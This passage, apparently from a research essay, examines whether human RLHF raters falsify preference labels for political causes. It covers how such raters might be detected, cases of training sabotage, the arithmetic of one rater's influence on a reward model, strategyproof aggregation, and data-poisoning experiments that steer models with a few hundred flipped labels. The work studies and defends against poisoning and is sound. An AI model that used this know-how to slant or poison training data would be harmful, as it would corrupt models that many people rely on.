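Anonymous surveys of raters would help most. They should cover why people applied, whether they have ever entered a rating they did not believe and, if so, why. Answers to the last question would distinguish activists from raters who hide their opinions only to get paid.

The survey would need a large sample. If one rater in a hundred had lied for a cause, a survey of 160 people, as many as the Communications Workers of America surveyed, would have about a one-in-five chance of including none of them. Raters would also need to trust that their employer could not see their answers, so a university or a union should run the survey rather than a data company.

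Survey researchers have a method for questions that people are afraid to answer. They give half the respondents a list of four harmless practices and ask only how many apply to them. The other half get the same list with a fifth item, such as "I have entered a false rating to change a model's views". If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.05, about 5% have probably done it, and no individual has had to admit it. But even with 10,000 raters, the margin of error would be around four percentage points, assuming that people's totals typically vary by about one item. The method could therefore detect lying for a cause if one rater in ten did it, but it could not distinguish one in a hundred from none.

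Direct anonymous questions are more precise but depend on honest answers, so researchers should use both. They could also ask members of campaign groups, including groups that already promote the thumbs-up button, whether they have worked as raters and, if so, what they did.

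## What evidence exists that raters do this

There is no well-known case of a rater who slanted their ratings to advance a political or moral cause. The closest is that of an anonymous contractor who admitted to sabotage. Survey experiments provide better evidence that some partisans knowingly give false answers, but the participants had nothing to lose by lying. Honest mistakes and sincere opinions can produce the same data as lies, so even a company that had every label would struggle to tell how often its raters misreport.

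### Admissions and accusations

In September 2026 a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they now either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or deliberately pick the worst output to sabotage the training. They said they had felt guilty about the work at first.

If the contractor told the truth, at least one rater has deliberately given false ratings, but they were not trying to move a model toward any view. Their wrong answers might make abortion law look too strict in one task and too lenient in the next, so over many tasks the errors would probably cancel out politically, and the random choices would only add noise. There is also no evidence that any model got worse, and the contractor doubted that their ratings made much difference.

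An activist would have more reason to stay silent than the saboteur, who thought the false ratings hardly mattered and so gave little away by admitting to them. An activist who believed that false ratings were working would not want a company to look for them. The contractors on OpenAI projects who spoke to Cox also did so anonymously, because they were not allowed to talk to the press. The lack of confessions is therefore only weak evidence that activists aren't submitting false ratings.

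In *This is Capitalism*, Luciana (2026) describes her job labeling language data in Spain for a firm that works for Apple. She was politically active before she took the job, and her experiences there radicalized her further. She lists refusal, individual protest, litigation, collective action and unionization as forms of resistance, but doesn't mention false labeling. She might leave it out even if she knew of cases, since she still works in the industry and wants public support. But her complaints are about how the company treats its workers, and someone with those complaints gains little by changing a model's political output.

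ByteDance fired an intern in August 2024 and said the intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training for a research project, according to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The company's accusation is stronger evidence than an anonymous confession, because ByteDance could inspect its own systems before commenting. But the intern worked on a technology team, not as a rater, and there is no sign of a political motive. ByteDance also commented only after rumors had reached Chinese news outlets, so companies may well deal with other cases quietly.

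In February 2025, users noticed that the standing instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without approval. The line was easy to find because it was in plain English and users could get Grok to display it. A rater who slanted a model on the same subject would leave only some odd preferences among many thousands as evidence.

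Accusations against raters are easy to make and hard to support. A critic could point to the liberal shift that Santurkar found in models tuned on human feedback, but honest raters or their guidelines could have produced that shift. To show that activists caused it, the critic would need to identify particular raters and give some reason to think they knew their labels were false. No well-known accusation seems to include such evidence.

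### Partisans who knowingly give false answers

Lying is easier to catch in a survey, because researchers can ask a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. Political scientists call it *expressive responding* when people profess a belief they don't hold in order to support their side or show hostility to the other.

The best-known test took place just after Trump's inauguration in January 2017, during a public argument about whether his crowd had been bigger than Barack Obama's in 2009. The political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans a photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Obama's obviously did, but they reported on Good Authority, a political science site, that 15% of Trump voters chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

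The nonvoters' error rate gives a rough estimate of how many people would get the question wrong through carelessness. If Trump voters were about as careless, then the remaining 12% of them knew the right answer and gave the wrong one. Schaffner and Luks also found that this was most common among Trump supporters with a strong interest in politics. That is a reason to worry about activist raters, since activists are very interested in politics.

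The finding has held up fairly well. *Do people lie about their beliefs to express support for their in-group?*, a conference poster, points out that Schaffner and Luks had not registered their design and analysis in advance, which makes a chance result more likely. But FORRT's record of replications, *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, reports that Robert Ross and Neil Levy repeated the experiment more than two years later and found the same pattern with a smaller effect. The effect may have shrunk because the argument about crowds was no longer news. PsyPost (2024) notes that the replication could not test whether Democrats would do the same on a question that embarrassed their side, or whether people in other countries would.

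Researchers agree much less about how often people do this on other questions. Ross and Levy, in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, describe considerable debate about whether people do it regularly, though most researchers find the crowd experiment convincing. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, also call the debate unresolved. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports on research suggesting that Republicans and Democrats may have sincerely disagreed about the state of the economy after the 2024 election.

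Most rating tasks leave room for sincere partisan answers, so they are more like a question about the economy than a question about two photographs. The crowd experiment is closer to the abortion task.

Even there, the comparison is imperfect. The survey respondents risked nothing by giving a false answer, while a rater might lose their income. The respondents also answered during a loud public quarrel and had an audience to impress or annoy, namely the researchers and whoever read the results. Raters have no such audience. These differences suggest that raters would lie less often than the Trump voters did. But a rater might hope to change a model that millions of people use, which is a better reason to lie than the respondents had, since their answers could not change the size of either crowd. Garrett and colleagues mention a wish to "sway others" as one possible motive for expressive answers,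 and people with that motive might find rating more tempting than a survey.

Money seems to reduce false answers. In experiments that the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues published in 2015, small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. Rating jobs resemble this paid condition when a company rejects bad work and a reviewer can tell which answer is right, but questions about tone often have no right answer to reward.

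But the payments may not have worked by discouraging lies. Some political scientists think that when partisans are unsure of a fact, they recall whatever makes their party look good and infer the answer from that. Paying them might just make them think harder. If so, many of the wrong answers that disappeared were sincere, and expressive responding is rarer than the experiments suggest.

### Partisans who label political text

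An experiment on labeling comes closer to what raters do. For *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to read sentences about what a political party says. Participants marked whether the party was for a policy, against it, or had taken no stance, or they answered that they didn't know. Some sentences were clear, such as one where Democrats call for a wealth tax on the richest Americans, and others were vague, such as one where Republicans say that many immigrants are crossing the border. Half the time, the researchers replaced the party's name with an X.

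Almost everyone gave the right answer on the clear sentences. Overall, people in both countries made practically no more mistakes about parties far from their own politics than about parties close to them, although the researchers had expected them to. On the vague sentences, there were small differences that depended on how the researchers scored the answers. Under a strict definition of a stance, Dutch participants far from the party were about ten percentage points more likely to be right than those close to it. Under a looser definition, Americans far from the party were about five points less likely to be right. Hiding the party's name did not reduce the effect of ideology.

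This is mildly reassuring. Partisans seem able to label their opponents' words accurately, and mostly do, when the instructions are clear and the text has an obvious meaning. But the experiment gave them little reason to lie. A Republican who mislabels Democrats as opposing a wealth tax does nothing for the Republican cause. To learn how activists behave, researchers would need labels that participants believed could affect something they cared about.

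Twitter's Birdwatch, which began in 2021 and is now called Community Notes, let volunteers attach notes to tweets they thought were misleading and rate whether other people's notes were helpful. In *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found that the politics of the people involved predicted these judgments far better than the content of the tweets or notes did. Users were more likely to write critical notes on tweets from the other side and to rate the other side's notes as unhelpful.

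Like AI raters, Birdwatch volunteers read a text and entered a judgment that affected what millions of others saw. But much of the bias could have come from honest behavior. A Democrat who checks only Republican tweets may write nothing false. The bias then comes from choosing which tweets to check, and AI raters usually can't choose their tasks that way. The ratings of notes are harder to explain by choice of tweets alone. But "helpful" is vague, and a partisan may sincerely find a note unhelpful because it defends a politician they think is dishonest. Allen, Martel and Rand did not conclude that the volunteers were lying, or that Birdwatch had failed to identify misleading tweets.

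The Birdwatch volunteers were also unpaid, so most of them presumably cared about the subject, and no manager was going to dismiss them for a partisan rating. Their behavior is a better guide to how raters recruited from political forums would act than to how people who sign up for $20 an hour do. Still, the same pattern could appear in any system that asks passionate people a loosely worded question and doesn't check their answers.

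### Honest ratings that look like lies

Research on labeling gives several reasons not to conclude that a group of raters are activists just because their ratings consistently favor a political cause.

Beliefs affect how people interpret a text. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked 641 people to rate 15 social media posts for toxicity, and measured their political and social attitudes. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic. They were more likely to call posts in African American English toxic, even though dialect alone doesn't make a post offensive. These differences can arise without anyone lying, because people who don't think a remark is racist will sincerely say that it isn't toxic. A manager who saw only the labels might still suspect a deliberate effort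 to protect racist posts.

Raters who misunderstand the rules can also appear politically biased. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators judging whether conversations met written definitions of various harms. Some flagged criticism of public figures as harmful without applying the definition, which might look like censorship on behalf of those in power. But the same annotators flagged death threats that had no identifiable target and put conversations in the wrong harm category. The researchers thought better training would probably reduce the mistakes with surface-level harm, which suggests that the annotators were reacting to alarming language rather than protecting politicians.

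Some ratings may not reflect a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, some people had rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to an exchange in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a request was. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. When two requests had the same meaning, raters' scores differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time.

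These errors were not random, so they did not simply average out. The raters who contradicted themselves least also scored requests as more harmful, by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The raters' ideology, demographics and psychology explained little or none of the inconsistency, even though a change that large could easily look like the work of a faction that wanted looser safety rules.

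Part of the 13-point gap may come from how the researchers measured consistency. A rater who scores nearly every request close to 100 has much less room to contradict themselves than one who uses the whole scale. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Neither point changes the lesson for anyone looking for activist raters, which is that a large, one-sided change in the majority's verdicts can occur without any political motive.

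A consistency test would not find activist raters either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent, even if everyone else takes it to mean "supportive". A rater who deliberately misreports in the same way every time would also look consistent, so a company that removed its most inconsistent raters would increase that rater's share of the remaining data.

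Working conditions could also push many honest raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work may change what people prefer. They propose to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. They suppose that a rater's probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the rater's state, such as rested or exhausted, and that the reward model learns the average of these probabilities over all the states in which people worked.

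To take an invented example, suppose raters choose a frank answer over a soothing one 70% of the time when they are rested and 40% of the time when they are exhausted. If 30% of the comparisons come from exhausted raters, the frank answer wins

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61,

or 61% of the time. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of 61%, but would not bring it back to 70%.

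The result would be the same if nobody were exhausted but 13% of the comparisons came from activists who always chose the soothing answer. The frank answer would win 0.87 × 0.7 = 0.61 of the time. Nobody could tell from the totals which workforce produced them. A record of who made each comparison would help a great deal, because the activists would never choose the frank answer, while the exhausted raters sometimes would. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that outside researchers cannot count on having raters' identities, and usually have no record of how long people had been working or what they had just read. Companies should find it easier to get this information.

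### How to tell what a rater intended

Even with a full record of each person's ratings, it would be hard to distinguish a liar from a sincere partisan. Suppose 1,000 raters do the abortion task. Ten know the statute and lie by always choosing B. Twenty sincerely believe the health exception doesn't exist in practice, so they also always choose B. The other 970 have no agenda but choose B by mistake 5% of the time.

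Repeating similar tasks can rule out carelessness as the reason a rater chose a wrong answer, but not sincere belief. In an invented example, about 79 people choose the wrong answer, B, on one task, and only ten of them are liars. After three similar tasks, almost none of the careless raters will have chosen the wrong answer every time, so the company has about 30 suspects left, of whom ten are liars and twenty are sincere. More tasks of the same kind won't separate these two groups, because both keep giving the same answer.

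Other evidence would have to show what the rater knew. A confession could do this, especially if it gave details the company could check against its records, such as which tasks the person had falsified and when. Cox's saboteur has described only a general habit. In the same article, a contractor who had used AI to do their work showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter. A document like that would make a confession of slanted ratings easier to believe.

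Private messages could be better evidence still, because people write them before they have any reason to explain themselves. A rater might tell a friend that answer A was right but that they had marked B to make the chatbot discourage abortion. That would establish both that the rater knew the rating was false and why they gave it. Cox describes Slack channels in which contractors on OpenAI projects ask each other for advice about suspicious submissions. But a sensible activist would not discuss false ratings in a channel that the employer can read, and companies would need a very good reason to search anyone's private conversations.

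A company could learn more from an experiment. It could have lawyers establish the answers to questions about abortion law, show raters the questions with the relevant passage of the statute, and promise a randomly chosen half of the raters a bonus for each correct answer. It could do the same with questions about tenancy law, which few people feel strongly about.

If the bonus improved accuracy equally on both subjects, the most likely explanation would be carelessness. If it improved accuracy mostly on abortion law, and mostly among raters whose earlier mistakes had favored one side, then at least some of them probably knew the right answer without the bonus. The passage needs to be on the screen because otherwise sincere partisans might only have looked up the law to earn the bonus. Some raters could still skim the passage until they were paid to read it carefully, but the task would be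 much more like comparing two photographs of a crowd.

This experiment would probably undercount the most committed activists. Someone who thinks a false rating could save lives will not give it up for a two-dollar bonus, so their answers would look like those of a partisan who sincerely believes them. A larger bonus would tempt more of them, and the company could vary the amount to see whether accuracy kept rising. The experiment would estimate how many raters lie when lying costs them little money, but it would not identify which ones, because any one person who did better with a bonus might have done so by chance.

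## The arithmetic of one rater's influence

When an activist deliberately mislabels comparisons about abortion law, their influence depends mainly on their share of the labels on that topic, which can be much larger than their share of the whole dataset. Labels on unrelated topics, such as cake recipes, teach a reward model little about which legal answer is better. Suppose a company collects a million comparisons, of which 2,000 concern abortion law. A rater who labels 200 of those 2,000 and nothing else supplies 0.02% of all the labels but 10% of those on abortion law.

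### How concentrated the work is

The most detailed figures date from 2022 and describe models that companies have since replaced. Ouyang and colleagues hired roughly 40 contractors, who each supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average. The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Some 1.1% of the prompts, or around 365, asked for a moral judgment, and 7.7% asked for an opinion. If the team split the moral questions evenly, each person got about nine. A contractor who got 37 would have supplied a tenth of the labels on moral questions.

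To save money, the researchers collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so no other contractor could outvote a false one. Ranking more answers to a prompt didn't give a contractor more influence, because the training procedure gave each prompt the same total weight, whether the contractor ranked four answers (six comparisons) or nine (36 comparisons). It therefore makes more sense to measure a rater's influence by counting prompts than by counting comparisons.

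Anthropic's data collection was at least as concentrated. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), when the researchers looked for their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. The researchers kept working with the ones they liked best and also hired others, so the proportions in the finished dataset may have differed.

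Those crowdworkers also chose their own subjects. They picked the better of two replies at each turn, and a conversation typically gave about four comparisons. Someone who held 25 conversations about their state's abortion law would have added about 100 comparisons to a dataset that eventually had about 162,000. That is 0.06% of the data, but it could easily have been nearly all the data on that law.

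The workforce is now much larger. Cox found a figure of more than ten thousand contractors in an internal document on OpenAI's projects, which makes the average share less than 0.01%. Project Lily has hundreds of contractors, and if it has 300, the average share is a third of one percent. But if the work is spread as unevenly among OpenAI's contractors as it was among Anthropic's in 2022, some of them have many times the average share.

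A company can also concentrate a topic's labels among a few raters by assigning the topic to specialists. If 20 of 10,000 contractors are lawyers and they grade all the legal answers, each lawyer provides about 5% of the labels on law. Letting raters skip tasks could have a similar effect. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. If raters could also skip subjects that upset them, many might skip abortion, leaving more of those prompts to the raters who were keen to grade them.

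Even random assignment gives some raters a large share of a narrow topic. Suppose a dataset has 20 prompts on one state's abortion law, and each is randomly assigned to one of 40 contractors. On average, three or four contractors will get at least two of these prompts, a tenth or more of the topic, without doing anything to arrange it.

### From a share of the labels to a change in the model

How much a given share matters depends on what the other raters choose. Suppose raters compare two kinds of accurate answer to questions about abortion. One is plain, and the other gently discourages the user from having an abortion. An activist always picks the discouraging answer.

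Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning scores into choices. In the version that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives, the probability that a rater prefers the discouraging answer is

*p* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)),

where *r*₁ is the score of the discouraging answer, *r*₂ is the score of the plain one, and exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Training picks the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With enough comparisons, *p* comes to equal the share of comparisons that the discouraging answer won. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the two scores:

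*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If each answer wins half the time, the gap is zero.

Now suppose that the other raters split evenly and the activist supplies a share *s* of the topic's labels. The discouraging answer wins half of the others' comparisons and all of the activist's, so

*p* = 0.5(1 − *s*) + *s*.

With a 1% share, *p* is 0.505 and the gap is 0.02. With a 10% share, *p* is 0.55 and the gap is 0.20. For small shares, the gap is about twice the share.

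The last stage of training magnifies these seemingly harmless gaps. It rewards the language model for writing high-scoring answers and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. A number called β sets the size of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives the optimum for this trade-off, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula. The trained model's probability of writing an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the discouraging answer against the plain one by exp(gap/β). This holds for both classic RLHF and DPO, because both are designed to reach the same optimum.

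The table shows the effect when β is 0.1. The last column assumes that there are only two kinds of answer and that the model started out writing each half the time.

| Activist's share of the topic's labels | Gap in scores | Odds multiplied by | Discouraging answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 1.002 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 2.5% | 0.05 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 4% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 69% |
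| 10% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 88% |

An average contractor would have no visible effect in a project with ten thousand people, but could have noticeably tilted the results on Ouyang and colleagues' team. Someone who supplied a tenth of the ratings on a topic could nearly decide the results for that topic.

But training magnifies everybody's preferences, not only the activist's. Suppose the other raters favor the plain answer 70 to 30. To bring the two answers level, the activist needs

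0.3(1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.5,

which gives a share of about 29%. With a 10% share, the discouraging answer would win 37% of the comparisons, and the trained model would write it about once in 200 answers. That is over 20 times as often as it would have without the activist, but few users would ever see it.

It is even harder for an activist to change the result by lying about a fact. In the abortion task, where answer B wrongly says that the law has no exceptions, suppose that honest raters choose B by mistake 5% of the time. The activist would then have to supply about 47% of the labels to produce a tie. A lone rater therefore has the most influence on questions where the other raters don't agree, which may include tone and emphasis.

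### What the example leaves out

The first half of the calculation, from choices to scores, has some experimental support. Anthropic's researchers checked whether the gap between two scores predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring answer. It did so very well for reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, but the gaps were slightly too small for models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers pooled all subjects, so a reward model could be accurate on average and still predict preferences poorly on a single subject such as abortion.

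A real reward model also doesn't learn each topic separately, so labels about contraception, divorce and medical advice affect what it learns about abortion law. This usually dilutes the activist's labels further, because other people supplied most of the labels on neighboring subjects, but it can also spread the activist's slant to subjects they never rated. Because topics have no sharp boundaries, nobody could calculate a real rater's share of the labels on one exactly.

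The second half of the calculation, from scores to answers, gives a limit that real training may not reach. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. If their model had reached the optimum, a 1% share would have multiplied the odds by a believable 2.7, but a 10% share would have multiplied them by more than 20,000, which is implausible. They trained for a limited number of steps and mixed in ordinary text from the model's earlier training, both of which limit how far a model moves toward the optimum. Anthropic's researchers also found that reward models became unreliable when training pushed toward very high scores. The table is therefore more useful for showing what makes a rater influential than for predicting the size of the effect, which is better estimated by experiments that poison real training data.

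The example also assumes that the activist picks the discouraging answer every time, that nobody notices, and that the company does no further training on the subject. If the company later trains the model with a rubric that rewards neutral answers, the tilt may disappear.

### Exaggeration, means and medians

The activist in the example has an extreme preference or pretends to have one. Most people's preferences are weaker, and how much they can gain by exaggerating depends on how the company combines the ratings.

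Suppose five raters compare the tone of two answers, A and B, on a seven-point scale, where 1 means A is far better, 4 means they are equally good and 7 means B is far better. Three raters slightly prefer A and enter 3. The other two, one of them an activist, slightly prefer B. If both honestly enter 5, the mean is 3.8 and A wins. If the activist enters 7 instead, the mean rises to 4.2 and B wins.

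The median, the middle score when all five are in order, is 3 in both cases. The activist's score is already above the median, so raising it further changes nothing. Lowering it wouldn't help either, because three raters entered 3 and the median would stay there. If the others had entered different scores, a lower score from the activist could only move the median toward A. As long as raters want the result to be as close as possible to their own opinion, none of them can gain by misreporting when the scores are combined by taking the median.

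But a median needs several scores for the same thing. If only one person rates each pair of answers, as usually happened in Ouyang and colleagues' project, the median is that person's score. With three raters, an activist can control the median if just one other rater scores the same way, whether honestly or not.

Companies can also discourage exaggeration by ignoring the strength of preferences. Anthropic's crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. An activist gained nothing by exaggerating a strong preference, but could still gain by claiming a clear preference when they had almost none, because the researchers would then count a comparison they would otherwise have discarded.

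Ouyang and colleagues had contractors score each answer from one to seven, but they trained the reward model on the contractors' rankings. A contractor could "bury" an answer by ranking it lower than they think it deserves, as voters sometimes do to a strong rival of their favorite candidate. A contractor who thinks an answer is second best of nine but ranks it last reverses seven of its eight pairwise comparisons.

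Even when choosing between two answers, a rater can exaggerate a weak preference by choosing the same way every time, and each false choice would look like an ordinary difference in taste. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weak preference for discouraging answers might choose them 60% of the time, because other qualities of the answers often matter more to them. If that person supplies 10% of the labels and everyone else splits evenly, discouraging answers win 51% of the comparisons. If the person always chooses them, they win 55%, and the gap in scores is five times as large.

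### Why existing methods reward lying

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Thomas Kleine Buening and three colleagues prove that this problem is not limited to seven-point scales. They represent an answer as a list of features, such as how much practical detail it has, and a labeler's preferences as a list of weights on those features. An answer's value to a labeler is the weighted sum of its features. *Social welfare* is the total value to all labelers. The algorithm estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons and then chooses what the model should write.

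One of their examples has two labelers, here called Anna and Ben. Applied to the abortion questions, the example would have Anna care only about moral discussion and Ben only about practical detail. A balanced answer has half a unit of each, and a sermon has three-quarters of a unit of moral discussion and no practical detail. If both labelers are honest, the balanced answer has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the sermon has 0.75, so an algorithm that maximizes welfare picks the balanced answer.

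Now Anna pretends to dislike practical detail as much as she likes moral discussion, by marking down answers that contain it. The balanced answer then appears to be worth nothing to her and 0.5 to Ben, while the sermon still appears to be worth 0.75 to her. The algorithm picks the sermon, so Anna really does get 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Ben gets nothing.

Some algorithms try to protect minorities by judging each answer by how well it satisfies its least satisfied labeler. These can also reward Anna's lie, because if she pretends to get no value from the balanced answer, she appears to be the labeler who most needs protection from it.

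A rater can do far more damage by lying about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose 39 raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1 each, and a fortieth cares only about a discouraging tone, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. One answer scores 0.99 on accuracy and 0 on the other two features. Another scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on discouraging tone and 0.995 on bullet points. The total value across all 40 raters is 38.6 for the first answer and 0.1 for the second.

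The fortieth rater realizes that an honest report will lose, so they claim to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 39. The accurate answer still appears to be worth 38.6, but the one with bullet points now appears to be worth 38.8, so the algorithm picks it. The liar gains 0.1, while the other raters lose all the value they would have got from the accurate answer. Because the trace of tone can be as small as one likes, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic labeler can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare".

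### The price of removing the incentive

A company could avoid this with a strategyproof algorithm, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, every such algorithm achieves only about 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in some cases. With 40 labelers, that is about 2.5%.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s about elections. If at least three candidates can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards a lie is one that always elects a particular voter's favorite. A strategyproof algorithm that did well in every case could serve as a voting rule and contradict the theorem. A rule that always follows one voter can choose badly. Suppose one of 40 raters always gets their way. Their favorite answer is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and their second choice is worth almost 1 to them and 1 to each of the others.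 Their favorite wins with a total value of 1, although the second choice would have given almost 40.

This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a method that does better in many other cases. They estimate each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of error, and take the median weight for each feature. They then choose the behavior that does best if the true medians lie at the least favorable end of those margins. In the bullet-point example, 39 raters give bullet points a weight of zero and one gives them 39, so the median is zero and the lie has no effect.

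The median rule avoids the theorem's result on the assumption that the model can change each feature by any amount without affecting the others. If so, the algorithm can settle accuracy, tone and bullet points separately, and on each one a labeler is in the same position as the activist with the seven-point scale. The assumption is reasonable for accuracy and bullet points, since an accurate answer can be written with or without bullet points. It is less reasonable for moral discussion and practical detail in a short answer, because more of one leaves less room for the other.

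If the algorithm knew everyone's reported weights exactly, the median rule would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. But the algorithm has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, so a labeler may still gain something by lying. The upper limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each labeler makes, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

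The rule can also lose welfare even if everyone is honest. One part of the limit on this loss shrinks as the number of labelers grows, because the median of a large group tends to be close to its average. Another part is proportional to the number of labelers divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each one makes. A company that doubled its labelers would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, to keep this second part from growing.

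Taking the median also discards honest but unusual opinions. If one lawyer among 40 raters knows why a health exception matters and gives it a large weight, while the others give it none, the median is zero, and the lawyer has no more influence than the liar in the bullet-point example. To use its experts' knowledge, a company would have to count their answers more heavily or ask only experts, and either choice would give an activist among them more influence.

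### How well the theory fits paid raters

The worst case requires an algorithm that lets one rater report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. The fortieth rater reported a weight 39 times that of any honest colleague, which an algorithm can accept if it estimates each rater's weights separately. But Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model on everyone's comparisons, so a rater could express a stronger preference only by choosing more consistently. A rater with 2.5% of the labels who always chose bullet points would create a score gap of about 0.05 if the others had no opinion about bullet points, and would have little effect where the others strongly preferred accuracy.

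This limit disappears if the activist is the only person to label a topic. The discouraging answer then wins every comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives an infinite gap in scores. Real training would stop at a finite gap, but nobody else's labels would reduce it. The crowdworkers who chose their own subjects for Anthropic could have come close to this position without special knowledge of the algorithm.

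The theory also assumes that labelers care only about what the model will write, not about earning or keeping a wage. Most raters probably care more about the wage, so few may lie even under a method that rewards lying. A company may therefore not need a perfectly strategyproof method, because most raters would have no reason to lie if doing so could move the model only slightly and might cost them their income.

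An activist would also need to know a lot to plan the best lie. The bullet-point trick works only if the activist knows what the other raters care about and which features tend to occur together in the answers. Exaggeration takes much less knowledge. A rater who wants the model to be more discouraging can choose the more discouraging answer every time without knowing how the others vote, and under a method that averages votes, this will normally push the model in that direction.

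The theory also assumes that each labeler has stable preferences to report or misreport, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up a preference on the spot. They say researchers should find out whether ratings measure anything real before deciding how to combine them. Committed activists probably do have stable opinions about their own cause, so this problem matters more for their colleagues. Raters with no settled opinion may split more or less at random, and a small, consistent minority has the most influence when the other raters are evenly split.

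The median rule protects only against a rater who acts alone. Several activists who misreport together, or one activist using several accounts, can move the median by outnumbering the other raters. This would take thousands of accounts among ten thousand raters, but only ten on a specialist topic with 19 raters.

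## What data-poisoning experiments show about small numbers of false labels

In laboratory experiments, a few hundred false labels or votes have changed how a small language model behaves. But the attackers could usually do things that raters can't, such as search the whole dataset for the best labels to falsify or write the answers themselves. None of the experiments described here tested whether one rater who lies only on their assigned tasks can shift a model's position on a political subject.

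Much of this work first appeared in 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Later researchers have added some theory, studied ordinary users' votes, and tested whether larger datasets protect against poisoning.

### Reversing labels

A rater who compares answers can change only which answer wins, so experiments that reverse existing labels are the most relevant. *RLHFPoison* used LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons that recorded which of two answers was less harmful. The researchers reversed 5% of the labels to favor longer answers, or about 16,500 labels if they used the whole dataset. After RLHF, the model's average answer grew from 63 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 86. On 73% of test prompts, its answer was longer than that of a model trained on unaltered labels.

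These attackers had searched the whole dataset for the most useful labels to reverse. For comparison, they reversed labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won. This is more like a rater who always votes for the longer answer, although it would take many such raters to produce so many labels. The average answer then grew to only 74 tokens, and the share of harmful answers rose from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% when the attackers chose the labels carefully. An attacker who cannot choose which labels to reverse may therefore achieve less of the intended effect and do more damage that a company's safety tests could detect.

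The same researchers used 5% false labels to make the tone of a model's answers more excitable. Exclamation marks appeared in 76% of its answers, up from less than 2%. This change in tone is closer to what an activist might want than longer answers are, but it has no political content.

Wu and colleagues needed far fewer labels. In their most extreme result, reversing about 90 labels, or 0.3% of a dataset of about 30,000 comparisons, made a reward model based on LLaMA-7B favor one target answer over nearly all others. When they reversed 1% of the labels and then trained a language model, it chose a target answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

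Ninety labels is a poor estimate of what an activist would need, though one person could easily produce that many. The attackers were promoting a single answer in a dataset that repeated many of the same prompts and answers, and Wu and colleagues cite this repetition as a key reason the attack worked. An activist promoting a political stance would have to influence answers to many differently worded questions. Wu and colleagues also ran the language-model experiment only once, because of its cost. In their other tests, attackers had to corrupt 5% of the labels to achieve complete success in promoting a product in a recommendation system, and in some simulated robot tasks, corrupting 10% worked only about half the time.

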